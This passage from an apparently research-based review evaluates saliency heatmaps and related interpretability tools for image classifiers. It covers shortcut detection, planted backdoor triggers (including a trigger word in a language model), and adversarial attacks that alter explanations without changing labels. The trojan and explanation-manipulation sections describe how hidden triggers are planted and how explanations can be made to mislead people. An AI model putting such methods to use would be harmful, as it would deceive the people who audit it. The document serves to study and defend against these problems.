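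Heatmaps have an advantage here over testing at another hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that some possible shortcuts, including the patient's position and sex, carry over to new hospitals. A network that relies on them can pass an external test, but a heatmap might at least show that the network is using the shoulders.

### Shortcuts that have no location

A heatmap can only show where evidence is, so it is little help with a shortcut that affects the whole picture. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell inpatients' portable X-rays from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its pictures with the colours inverted. Zech and colleagues discovered this by looking at the X-rays themselves.

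A heatmap that marks the lungs doesn't guarantee that the network has avoided shortcuts. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* describes networks trained to distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonia using X-rays cropped to the lungs. Cropping removed the markers and most of the differences in position, but the networks still learned to use differences between the data sources. Every heatmap from such a network falls on or near the lungs because the cropped images show nothing else.

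A heatmap can look plausible even when the network relies on a shortcut. Clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM heatmaps for *PulmoX-Net*, a network that sorts chest X-rays into nine categories. They found that 93% focused at least partly on the lungs or chest, and rated the heatmaps' plausibility 4.39 out of 5 on average. But the review covered only correctly classified X-rays, and even a network that recognised the X-ray machine from the texture of the lungs could have scored well. The clinicians also saw signs of attention to artefacts in 9% of the heatmaps. It would be worth editing those X-rays to check whether the artefacts affected the network's predictions.

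Testing the dataset is a more direct way to find shortcuts that have no location in the image, such as sharpness. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each detect one suspected shortcut. If one of these networks can separate the X-rays with COVID-19 from those without, the dataset contains that shortcut. The tests found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular public dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals put together. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes free software that checks a dataset and suggests which X-rays a person should review. Both approaches can find a problem before anyone trains a classifier, but neither can show whether a particular classifier relies on it.

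### Planting faults on purpose

Successful cases don't show how often heatmaps miss a shortcut, because shortcuts that nobody finds go unreported. Experimenters can solve this by planting a shortcut on purpose, so they know what the heatmap should reveal.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues deliberately introduced four kinds of fault in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020). To create a shortcut, they pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained network could tell empty skies from empty forests with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds. They tested about 15 heatmap methods, but not Grad-CAM.

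They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs with the network's predictions and heatmaps, and said, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), whether they would recommend selling the network. The heatmaps were gradient maps, Integrated Gradients, or SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of a picture.

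| Planted fault | What the heatmaps showed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Background predicts the class | The background was bright | Were unsure, with median ratings of 2, 2 and 3 |
| 10% of training labels wrong | Almost no change for the mislabelled pictures | Rejected the network because of its predictions |
| Some weights reset to random values | No change for several methods, as in the randomisation test | Rejected the network because of its predictions |
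| Pictures of a kind not used in training | Often looked like heatmaps from a suitable network | Rejected the network because of its predictions |

The shortcut was the only fault that the heatmaps clearly revealed. Most testers noticed that the heatmaps weren't bright where they expected, yet some still recommended the network. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people failed to identify faulty networks using heatmaps. That seems slightly too harsh for the shortcut. The median ratings for a sound network were 4, 4 and 3, and the shortcut lowered the rating by two points with gradient maps and SmoothGrad.

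Knowing what dogs look like also made the other faults easy to catch from the predictions alone. A tester who couldn't recognise the breeds, or a doctor reading a scan with an uncertain diagnosis, might have to rely more on the heatmaps.

### Whether the shortcut has to be known in advance

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether heatmaps help someone find a shortcut they don't already suspect. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the images in one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the shortcut to images from other classes made it assign more than 85% of them to that class, and as sound if it assigned fewer than 10%. They tested gradient maps, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients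 and Guided Backpropagation, but not Grad-CAM.

When a picture contained the tag or the stripes, the faulty network's heatmaps marked them. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

The heatmaps also raised false alarms. For the dog photographs with a tag, Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM, a similarity score where 1 means identical, to compare each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the tag. The gradient maps scored 0.71 for the faulty network and 0.76 for the sound one. The tag was just as bright when the network ignored it, perhaps because the tag has sharp edges. A bright tag is therefore a reason to try removing the tag, but it isn't enough to conclude that the network relies on it.

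To imitate a user who doesn't know about the shortcut, the experimenters compared heatmaps from the faulty and sound networks on pictures without the tag. They conclude that the heatmaps gave no useful warning. This is unsurprising, because a heatmap can't mark a tag that isn't in the picture. The two networks' heatmaps differed quite a lot (the SSIM for gradient maps of hand X-rays was 0.37), but two sound networks might differ as much, and a user couldn't tell from the difference that a tag was involved.

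*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the conclusion and argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a score for comparing how well different kinds of explanation do this. But even if explanations differ measurably between faulty and sound networks, that may not help someone who has only one network and doesn't know whether it is faulty.

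Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Only some were warned about possible shortcuts. Besides SmoothGrad heatmaps, the study included TCAV and influence functions. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept defined by the user's example pictures, and influence functions rank the training pictures by their effect on a prediction. A control group saw only the predictions. The table gives the median rating for recommending the network, on the same scale from 1 to 5.

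| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group's median rating for the faulty network fell below 3, the middle of the scale. Heatmaps made people more doubtful, lowering the median by one point compared with no explanation, but not enough to reject the network. A warning didn't help the people with heatmaps. After a warning, only the people with TCAV rejected the network, and TCAV can test for a tag only if the user thinks to supply pictures of tags.

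The source tag on the horses and the padding around the aeroplanes show that heatmaps can reveal a shortcut that nobody knew about. Both appeared in a fixed part of many pictures, and experts examined a large number of heatmaps. Adebayo's participants had less evidence, and the clean pictures used for comparison did not contain the shortcut. A developer who looks at only a few typical pictures could similarly miss a rare shortcut.

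Adebayo and colleagues recommend using heatmaps to confirm a suspected shortcut that is visible in the image. The user chooses pictures that contain the shortcut and requests the heatmap for the class it predicts. In the doctor and nurse example, the user would look at the "nurse" heatmap for a picture of a female doctor.

### Chest X-ray heatmaps compared with radiologists

Doctors might also use a heatmap to find the disease itself. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists at locating abnormalities on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but all of them were significantly worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind the radiologists on abnormalities that were small or had complicated shapes, as one would expect from its coarse grid. Its heatmaps tended to be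 more accurate when the network was more confident.

Results can be much better on an easier task. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, Grad-CAM's brightest point fell on the tumour in 91% of 912 CT images, and the average overlap with radiologists' outlines was 0.72. Grad-CAM missed or barely marked only a few tumours, most of which were under 3 mm across or had low contrast.

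These results measure localisation accuracy, not faithfulness. The difference may not matter to a doctor who wants to find the tumour, but a developer looking for shortcuts needs to know whether the heatmap shows what the classifier used.

### Whether heatmaps improve people's decisions

The first user studies of Grad-CAM tested Guided Grad-CAM, which adds fine detail to the heatmap. In one, Selvaraju and colleagues took photographs containing two kinds of object, such as a horse and a person, and made a picture of the evidence for one of them. They asked 43 online workers which object the picture showed. With Guided Grad-CAM, 61.23% of the answers were correct, compared with 44.44% for Guided Backpropagation alone. Guessing would give 50%, so Guided Backpropagation did not help, and Guided Grad-CAM was only about 11 points better than chance.

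In the other study, 54 workers compared explanations from VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet. Both networks had classified every photograph correctly, so the workers could judge them only by the explanations. They rated which network seemed more reliable, from −2 (clearly AlexNet) to +2 (clearly VGG-16). The average was +1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and +1.00 with Guided Backpropagation.

People therefore preferred the better network with either method, and the Grad-CAM part added only 0.27. The result also depends on the better network having more convincing heatmaps. As the cropped lungs illustrate, a network that relies on a shortcut might have heatmaps that look just as good, and the study didn't test whether people would notice the shortcut.

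Later studies were less encouraging. Alqaraawi and colleagues found that heatmaps made with relevance propagation somewhat improved people's understanding of a network but were of limited use for predicting its output on new pictures, according to a 2020 paper by Adebayo and colleagues. Other studies cited in that paper cast doubt on whether heatmaps help people spot wrong predictions or do better at a task. A large study by Nguyen and colleagues found heatmaps no more effective than showing people the most similar training pictures, according to a 2022 paper by Adebayo and colleagues.

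The lung cancer study reports a much more positive result. Three radiologists read the 912 CT images without heatmaps and then again with Grad-CAM. On the second reading, they made about one error instead of about 30, which raised their accuracy from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read around 25% faster.

The radiologists always read the images without heatmaps first, so familiarity could explain some of the improvement in speed and accuracy when they read them again with heatmaps. A bright spot also shows that the network predicts a tumour there, and the radiologists might have done as well with the prediction alone. Separating these effects would require one group that read the images twice without heatmaps and another that saw only the predictions. It would also help to include cases where the network was wrong, since a convincing heatmap could then lead a doctor to the wrong answer.

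### Current recommendations for pathology

Experts disagree about whether a medical classifier needs explanations. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* cites a panel of 37 experts, convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology, that rated reliable labels, good performance and performance on new data as essential for AI-based biomarkers, but explanations as only recommended. On this view, a tool that succeeds in clinical trials can be worth using even if nobody can explain each prediction. The review also cites Ghassemi and colleagues, who argue that current explanations often give false hope when doctors make decisions about an individual patient.

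According to the review, explanations aren't always necessary but are likely to matter more for high-risk uses, such as predicting whether a patient will respond to a treatment, and for new tools. The review recommends choosing a method for the specific clinical question, because no method is best for every question.

It also calls for checking separately whether changing the tissue marked by a heatmap changes the prediction, and whether that tissue makes sense to a pathologist. A heatmap can pass one check and fail the other. For example, a heatmap that marks the edge of the slide makes no medical sense, but if covering the edge changes the prediction, the heatmap has correctly found a shortcut.

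According to the review, gradient-based heatmaps in pathology are sensitive to differences in scanners, stains and hospitals, so a heatmap that looks sensible at one hospital needs checking at others. Covering tissue with a solid colour can also give misleading results, as the grey holes in a deletion test can.

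## Finding misused features with an atlas

Carter and colleagues used their activation atlas to find classifier mistakes they hadn't suspected, then checked them by pasting objects into photographs. Heatmaps, by contrast, can reveal a shortcut only if someone chooses pictures that contain it.

### Locomotives, baseballs and noodles

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* compares similar classes using maps with one class on each side. On the map for "snorkel" and "scuba diver", clear tubes appeared on the snorkel side. Something round, shiny and metallic appeared on the scuba side, and it also strongly supported the class "steam locomotive". Carter and colleagues concluded that the network was using its locomotive feature to recognise divers' air tanks. Consistent with this, adding part of a locomotive to a photograph of a snorkeller pushed the network towards "scuba diver".

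The map for "grey whale" and "great white shark" had a similar oddity. One feature on the shark side looked like a shark's white teeth and pink mouth, but it also resembled the red stitching on a baseball, and the class it supported most was "baseball". Pasting a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the top label to "great white shark", and pasting in a larger one changed it to "baseball".

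Carter and colleagues call these multi-use features, meaning detectors that respond to very different things that look alike. The map for "frying pan" and "wok" instead revealed a shortcut, in which the classifier treated noodles as evidence for "wok", probably because the training pictures showed noodles in woks more often than in frying pans. Pasting noodles into a photograph of a frying pan lowered the "frying pan" score, but by less than the objects pasted in the other examples had lowered the scores for the original classes. The noodles' position on the map had suggested a weaker effect, because they were closer to the centre, where features favour neither class strongly.

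The two kinds of mistake probably need different remedies. More training pictures of noodles in frying pans should weaken the noodle shortcut. But the baseball mistake can happen without any misleading link between sharks and baseballs in the training pictures. Those pictures may never have shown a whale next to a baseball, so training wouldn't have taught the network to keep the two features apart.

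Carter and colleagues then ran a larger test, using ten patches for each comparison and 1,000 training images of the original class. The patches changed the label to the intended class in about 2 in 5 images. This rose to about 1 in 2 when they chose the best of the four corners and the most effective patch size for each image. They also tested patches of random noise, to check that the objects weren't working only by covering evidence for the original class.

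Success varied a lot between patches. OpenAI, whose researchers developed the atlas with colleagues at Google, reports a success rate of 45% for noodles and up to 93% for some patches that exploit multi-use features. It doesn't say whether those figures are based on the best corner and size, so they aren't directly comparable with the averages.

### How much the pasted objects prove

The baseball result is better evidence than most in this field because the atlas led to a surprising prediction that could easily have failed. Few people would guess that adding a baseball to a photo of a whale would make the network classify it as a shark. Carter and colleagues therefore learned something from the atlas about how the network behaves, which they could not have learned from a picture that merely looked convincing.

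The article doesn't show how often an atlas leads to a correct prediction. It presents three of the 499,500 possible pairs of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Carter and colleagues say that some comparisons reveal no patches that fool the network and that some features on the maps have no effect when pasted into an image, but they don't count these failures. They tested only one network, and they expect a different approach to be better for finding such patches systematically. Patches computed directly to fool a network work far more reliably.

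The experiments also don't quite establish that the baseball raises the "great white shark" score through the shared feature. It might do so through another feature that the map doesn't show. A more direct test would be to suppress the shared feature inside the network and check whether the baseball still raises the score. Random noise is also a rather weak control. Pasting in unrelated objects, such as a shoe or a teapot, would show whether the effect is specific to baseballs.

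### Automating the search

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) made similar "copy-paste" examples for a network that recognises scenes. They started from descriptions of the neurons that contribute most to each class, and some of their examples also relied on neurons that respond to several unrelated things. But a person still had to interpret the explanations and decide what to paste.

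Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, automated the search. Their method, SNAFUE, starts with a source class and a target class, such as "grey whale" and "great white shark". An image generator first produces synthetic patches that make the network assign the target class to pictures of the source class. These patches work well but are often hard to describe, so SNAFUE records the network's activations for them in the layer before the logits and searches 265,457 real photographs for ones with similar activations. It takes the 300 closest matches, leaving out any that the network might label as the target class. It then pastes each one into 50 pictures of the source class and keeps the ten that work best.

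SNAFUE found successful patches for all nine earlier ImageNet examples that Casper and colleagues knew of, including the three from the atlas article. Most of these patches resembled the ones people had found. The network was an 18-layer ResNet, whereas the atlas article used InceptionV1, so these confusions aren't peculiar to one network.

They next ran a broad search, pairing each of the 1,000 classes with the five classes the network most often confused it with. This gave 5,000 pairs and 50,000 patches.

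| Patches | Share that worked on at least half of the source pictures |
|---|---|
| All SNAFUE patches | 6.9% |
| Best SNAFUE patch for each pair | about 19% |
| Control: patches cut from pictures of the target class | 10.4% |

A control patch cut from a picture of a shark contains real evidence for "shark", so it should often work. SNAFUE's patches had passed a filter meant to remove such evidence, yet they still succeeded two-thirds as often as the control patches. A control with random photographs would show more clearly how much the search adds. SNAFUE also chose and tested its patches on the same 50 pictures, which probably inflates the figures a little, although the control patches went through equally strict screening.

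Both kinds of mistake found in the atlas appeared again. Pasting a cat onto an envelope made the network classify the image as a carton, presumably because cats sit in boxes in many training pictures. Red and orange cars made the network more likely to classify pictures as "fiddler crab", a mistake that seems more likely to come from a multi-use feature.

The method worked much worse for unrelated classes. Casper and colleagues tried to make the network mistake ten kinds of clothing for ten traffic-related objects, because a car that mistakes a pedestrian for something else could be dangerous. Only one of the 1,000 patches worked on at least half of the pictures, though the synthetic patches usually did. The results can also be hard to interpret. One set of patches that made the network confuse two breeds of dog contained brown animals, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and nobody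 could tell by looking which of these mattered.

### Planting triggers to get a known answer

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), like Adebayo and colleagues, planted faults so they knew what a tool should find, in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They trained a 50-layer ResNet further on slightly altered data, so that it learned to give a wrong label whenever a certain trigger appeared. Security researchers call this kind of planted weakness a trojan or backdoor.

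There were 12 triggers, four of each type:

- patches pasted into a picture, such as a clownfish that produces the label "albatross"
- styles applied to the whole picture, such as the texture of elephant skin, which produces "ice cream"
- objects that occur naturally in photographs, such as a fork, which produces "cicada"

The patches and styles worked in 82% to 100% of test pictures, and the natural objects in 31% to 43%. The network's accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 2.9 percentage points.

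Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods under very favourable conditions. They gave each method 100 pictures that contained a trigger patch and measured how well the heatmap matched the patch's location. As in earlier tests, an edge detector was the baseline. Only occlusion beat it consistently, in both the ResNet and a VGG network. Five other methods, including plain gradient maps, did modestly better than the baseline on average. They list Guided Grad-CAM among the 16 methods, but not ordinary Grad-CAM.

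This test measures localisation accuracy, so a faithful heatmap could score poorly. But the methods also had an advantage, because they were given pictures containing the trigger. A real investigator would have to find such pictures first, which is much of the work of identifying the trigger.

Feature synthesis methods don't need those pictures, because they create images that push the network towards the suspicious class. Casper and colleagues compared seven existing methods, four of which were versions of feature visualisation, and added two of their own, including SNAFUE. For each trigger, people saw ten images from one method and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The study had 1,000 participants, with 100 for each of the nine methods and 100 who saw the images from all nine.

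No single method helped people choose correctly more than half of the time, and none worked for the styles. The best methods were SNAFUE and two that use an image generator to make patches. Combining all nine methods gave the highest score, though not by a statistically significant margin.

Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis achieves more than attribution while needing less. It does seem to need less, but the results don't rank the two approaches directly, because attribution was scored by location and synthesis by people's answers. Planted triggers may also be easier to find than natural mistakes, because networks tend to learn them very strongly.

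The benchmark didn't include an activation atlas. The most similar methods it tested visualised single neurons inside the network, and these did poorly. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network recognises a trigger through a pattern across many neurons, which is also the reason an atlas shows combinations of neurons. An atlas might therefore do better on the natural objects. A cell labelled "cicada" that showed forks would be the same sort of clue as the baseball.

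An activation atlas would probably miss the patches. An atlas made from ordinary photographs wouldn't contain them. Even with the altered training data, a patch that appears in 1 in 3,000 pictures and covers 8% of each would supply only about 27 of a million activation vectors, too few to show up in a cell that averages 2,500 vectors.

### The 2024 competition

The organisers then invited others to beat their best score, 49%, and to find another four natural triggers, which they kept secret. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that Yun and colleagues set a new record by training an image generator to produce patches that fool the network. MIT CSAIL, which ran the contest, lists FEUD in second place on its *Challenges and Prizes* web page. FEUD computes a patch, has another model describe it in words, and uses an image generator to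 make it look more natural.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives FEUD's results for each trigger. The averages in the last column are calculated from those results.

| Type of trigger | People who chose the right trigger | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | clownfish 92%, smiley 82%, green star 45%, strawberry 17% | 59% |
| Natural object | sandwich 88%, fork 85%, donut 76%, apple 3% | 63% |
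| Style | jellybeans 27%, jaguar 13%, elephant skin 5%, wood grain 5% | 12.5% |

The overall average is 45%, so the runner-up didn't beat the old record. For styles, people scored exactly at chance. The 3% for the apple is more worrying. It is far below chance, so the images must have led people to a wrong answer. FEUD had described that trigger as a blue and green object in someone's hands.

The secret triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Yun and colleagues found all four, as did Nicolson with TextCAVs, a method that measures how strongly a class depends on a concept given only as a word. But both entries compared the altered network with a clean one. Nicolson listed the concepts that influenced the altered network more than they influenced an ordinary ImageNet network. Someone looking for a mistake like the baseball has no clean network to compare with, because the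 mistake arose in ordinary training.

An entry that used SNAFUE found only the spoon trigger. Its answer for the trigger that produced "punching bag" was boxing gloves, but the competition's correct answer was a potted plant. The network may well still use boxing gloves to recognise punching bags.

### Tools since the competition

Several newer tools automate parts of what Carter and colleagues did by eye. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, studied neurons in the vision transformer of CLIP, the model that matches pictures with text. Switching off one neuron reveals little, because others compensate. They instead calculated what each neuron contributes to the output through the later attention layers. For a typical neuron this contribution matters in fewer than 2% of pictures, and it points in roughly one direction $r$. Since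 CLIP represents pictures and text in the same space, they could approximate that direction with a small set of descriptions:

$$r \approx \sum_j \gamma_j\, t_j$$

Here $t_j$ is CLIP's vector for a piece of text, and most of the weights $\gamma_j$ are zero. The main descriptions for one neuron included a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and a Bullmastiff's neck folds. When two concepts shared neurons, the researchers generated pictures that combined one class with things linked to another, and a significant share of these pictures fooled CLIP. This method follows the same steps as the baseball experiment, but a program finds the overlaps and makes the pictures.

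Searches for planted triggers also find weaknesses that nobody planted. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) describes a search method that needs no pictures containing the trigger. It flagged nearly all of ten altered networks, but also half of ten clean ones. The method flags a network only if the trigger it finds fools that network most of the time, so the clean networks it flagged had real weaknesses. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural trojans and attribute them to shortcuts in the training data. A person who finds one can't easily tell whether someone planted it.

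Sparse autoencoders could replace browsing an atlas with searching a list of features. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested whether these autoencoders recover concepts that people had labelled in photographs of scenes. On almost all measures, they matched the labels better than k-means, one of the clustering methods Carter and colleagues had tried. But finding a known concept is easier than noticing that a network misuses one.

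Reese and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features on every layer of a language model with a planted trigger word, and found no feature that they could tie to the trigger. The features changed when the trigger appeared, but they changed in much the same way for a harmless word. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) found directions that represent planted triggers and used them to remove the triggers' effect. But finding these directions requires knowing how the trigger works, so the method can't yet search for unknown triggers.

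## What the tools show when the input is adversarial

An attacker may alter a picture to change its label, its explanation or both. Each case needs its own evidence, because a heatmap that stays in place when an attack targets only the label may still move when an attack targets the heatmap.

### Attacks on the label alone

Selvaraju and colleagues used an attack of this kind as evidence for their claim that Grad-CAM is robust. They imperceptibly altered the photograph of the cat and dog so that VGG-16 labelled it "airliner" with a probability of 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell from 0.4 to about 10<sup>−20</sup>, and that of "tiger cat" from 0.2 to less than 10<sup>−16</sup>. The Grad-CAM heatmaps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still marked the right animals.

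This result is less surprising given that Grad-CAM starts from a class's logit, not its probability. To produce those probabilities, the "airliner" logit must have been about 46 higher than the "boxer" logit. An attack could create that gap by raising only the "airliner" logit, in which case the "boxer" heatmap would probably change little.

The attack did change the animals' logits, though. The "boxer" logit went from about 0.7 above the "tiger cat" logit to about 8.7 below it, so the network's evidence for at least one of the animals had changed a lot. The heatmaps couldn't show this because programs rescale every heatmap to the same maximum brightness.

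One photograph is also very little evidence. In *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018) report results for 5,000 ImageNet pictures and a 19-layer VGG network. They made Grad-CAM heatmaps for the class the network had predicted before the attack and drew boxes around the bright parts.

| Pictures | Wrong box | Overlap with the original heatmap |
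|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.68% | 1 |
| Attack on the label | 67.74% | 0.77 |
| Attack on the label and the heatmap | 76.02% | 0.64 |

An ordinary attack hardly affected the boxes, which supports Selvaraju and colleagues' claim. But when the attack also targeted the heatmap, the error rose by more than nine points. The original result therefore shows only that Grad-CAM can withstand attacks that don't target its heatmap.

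In *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Gu and Tresp argue against calling this robustness, because when a network changes its decision from "tiger cat" to "airliner", the explanation should change too. They made heatmaps for the class VGG-16 predicted before and after each of three kinds of attack. With the existing methods they compared, the two heatmaps looked the same.

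That is a harder test than the one in the Grad-CAM paper. A heatmap for "boxer" on the altered photograph shows which parts of the image still count as evidence for a boxer, so it makes sense that it highlights the dog. But it can't show why the network chose "airliner", which is what someone investigating the mistake wants to know.

Two identical heatmaps can both be correct. Suppose a network has one feature map for fur and one for wings. At the cat's location in the original photograph, the fur value is 4 and the wing value is 0. An adversarial attack swaps the two values. If fur supports "tiger cat" and wings support "airliner" with equal weights, the heatmap for "tiger cat" before the attack is the same as the heatmap for "airliner" after it. The heatmaps correctly show where the evidence was, but not that the network now detects wings on a cat.

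I agree with Gu and Tresp that an unchanged heatmap doesn't explain the mistake, but I disagree if they mean that it must be unfaithful.

Their solution is to make Guided Backpropagation maps for two classes, rescale them and subtract one from the other. Like Finer-CAM, this shows what favours one class over another. On a photograph of a vulture, the map marked the bird's head when an attack failed and its wings when an attack changed the label to "kite". They also altered the pixels that each method marked on adversarial pictures. The network recovered the right label more often when their maps were used to choose the pixels, which is better evidence than the single vulture photograph. They assume that the attacker doesn't know about the method.

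*DiffGradCAM* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) makes a similar argument about a different threat, in which someone trains a network to produce misleading heatmaps while its decisions stay accurate. Softmax probabilities depend only on differences between logits, so the method explains a difference between logits instead of a single logit.

An attack that changes the predicted label can also distort the Grad-CAM heatmap for the true class. Kotyan and Vargas (2021), in *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, compared two kinds of attack on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. When an attack changed every pixel slightly, the true class's heatmap was badly distorted. The wrong class's heatmap moved to roughly where the true class's had been, so the heatmap for the predicted class appeared to stay in place even though the prediction had changed. When an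 attack changed a few pixels strongly, the true class's heatmap hardly changed, while the wrong class's heatmap moved towards the altered pixels or away from them.

These results conflict with the airliner example, but they come from a few pictures that Kotyan and Vargas judged by eye. Their formula also starts from the probability, whereas Selvaraju and colleagues used the logit. This could matter a great deal for a successful attack. Write $p_c$ for the probability of the true class, and suppose the network is nearly certain of the wrong class $d$. Then

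$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \approx p_c\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} - \frac{\partial S_d}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right)$$

Rescaling removes the factor $p_c$ and leaves a comparison between the two classes. A heatmap for "tiger cat" made this way would omit any place where the evidence for "airliner" was stronger. Some of the distortion may therefore come from this choice of target and not from a change in the evidence for the true class.

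If a classifier's heatmaps stay the same while an attack makes it get more pictures wrong, they are a poor guide to whether the attack is working. Yet people still treat stable heatmaps as a good sign. *ANROT-HELANet* (2025), which describes a classifier that learns new classes from a few examples, shows Grad-CAM heatmaps for four objects under increasingly strong attacks. The brightest region stayed in about the same place as accuracy fell, and the paper interprets this as robustness.

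*Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) uses Grad-CAM to show which image regions support the attacker's chosen class, including in failed attacks, where that support wasn't enough to change the label. The paper states that the heatmaps are only qualitative and don't establish what caused the prediction.

### Attacks on the explanation alone

An attacker may prefer to change the heatmap and leave the label alone. If a network correctly finds a tumour but the heatmap highlights healthy tissue, a doctor might take a biopsy from the wrong place, and the prediction itself would not look suspicious.

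Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested gradient maps, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on altered versions of 512 ImageNet pictures that a small convolutional network had classified correctly. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation for a reference input. The network gave every altered picture the same label as the original, and its confidence didn't change much.

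The heatmaps changed a lot. In one example, altering a photograph of a trailer truck moved the bright area of all three heatmaps from the truck to a cloud above it. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate, but it was still vulnerable.

Even random noise had a large effect by one measure. Ghorbani and colleagues compared the 1,000 brightest pixels before and after adding noise, and on average fewer than 30% were the same. But this measure exaggerates how different the heatmaps would look to a person. Gradient maps are speckled, so a bright pixel can easily swap places in the ranking with its neighbour. The random noise did not change the heatmaps' overall shape much, whereas the deliberate attacks did. An overlap just under 30% is also far from a complete change, since two unrelated rankings of about 50,000 pixels would share only about 2% of their top 1,000.

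The problem extends beyond heatmaps. Ghorbani and colleagues also attacked influence functions, using 200 photographs of roses and sunflowers. After the attack, on average only two of the five most influential training pictures stayed in the top five. For one sunflower, the most influential pictures changed from sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses, although the network became even more confident that the flower was a sunflower.

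Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose what the new heatmap looks like. They altered a photograph of a dog so that its heatmap closely matched one from a photograph of a cat. In another example, the heatmap spelled out that the explanation was manipulated.

They tested 100 pictures for each of six methods on VGG-16:

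- gradient maps
- gradient times input
- Integrated Gradients
- Guided Backpropagation
- relevance propagation
- PatternAttribution, which multiplies a network's weights by learned patterns in the backward pass

Every picture kept its label, and the network's outputs barely changed. They got comparable results with three other networks, including a ResNet.

An explanation that spells out a message is useless to a doctor, but it may still be faithful in a narrow sense. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that a gradient map measures how sensitive the network is at one exact input. If the input changes, the sensitivity can change too, so the maps from before and after the change can both be correct. The method has then worked as designed, and the fragility comes from how sharply the network's output curves. This defence works for a researcher studying gradients, but not for someone who assumes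 that two pictures that look the same and get the same label have the same explanation.

Both papers assume that the attacker has the network's weights. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, presented an attack that needs only the network's predictions and explanations, which an online service might provide to any user. They tested it on a ResNet and a vision transformer on ImageNet, and compared it with random noise of matching strength.

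They measured the change in a heatmap by adding up the differences at every pixel and dividing by the original heatmap's total. A heatmap that disappears has changed by 100%, and one that moves to an entirely different place has changed by 200%. The table shows one of the weaker attacks. DeepLIFT SHAP is a version of DeepLIFT that estimates Shapley values.

| Network and method | Change in heatmap, attack | Change in heatmap, noise | Change in confidence, attack |
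|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, gradient maps | 56% | 46% | 1.5 points |
| ResNet, DeepLIFT SHAP | 49% | 42% | 1.5 points |
| Vision transformer, gradient maps | 58% | 30% | 0.9 points |
| Vision transformer, DeepLIFT SHAP | 89% | 41% | 1.4 points |

The attack clearly changed the vision transformer's explanations more than noise did, but noise alone would have caused most of the change in the ResNet's. Pesce and colleagues write that their attack significantly outperforms noise of equal strength, but with DeepLIFT SHAP on the ResNet, noise changed the explanations slightly more in the mildest cases. The attack's alterations were also somewhat more visible than the noise. The result is still worrying for vision transformers, whose predictions were more stable than the ResNet's but whose explanations were less stable.

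None of these three papers tested Grad-CAM, so summaries that list it among the methods they showed to fail are mistaken. We can't assume their results apply to Grad-CAM, because its averaging step removes some noise and its heatmap starts from perhaps 196 values instead of 50,000.

There is more direct but limited evidence that an attacker can control a Grad-CAM heatmap. In *SentiNet*, Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018) altered the whole of one photograph so that its heatmap for "toaster" looked the same as the heatmap from a photograph with an adversarial patch. They aimed to reproduce the heatmap, not to keep the label fixed.

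### Attacks on both, with a known cause

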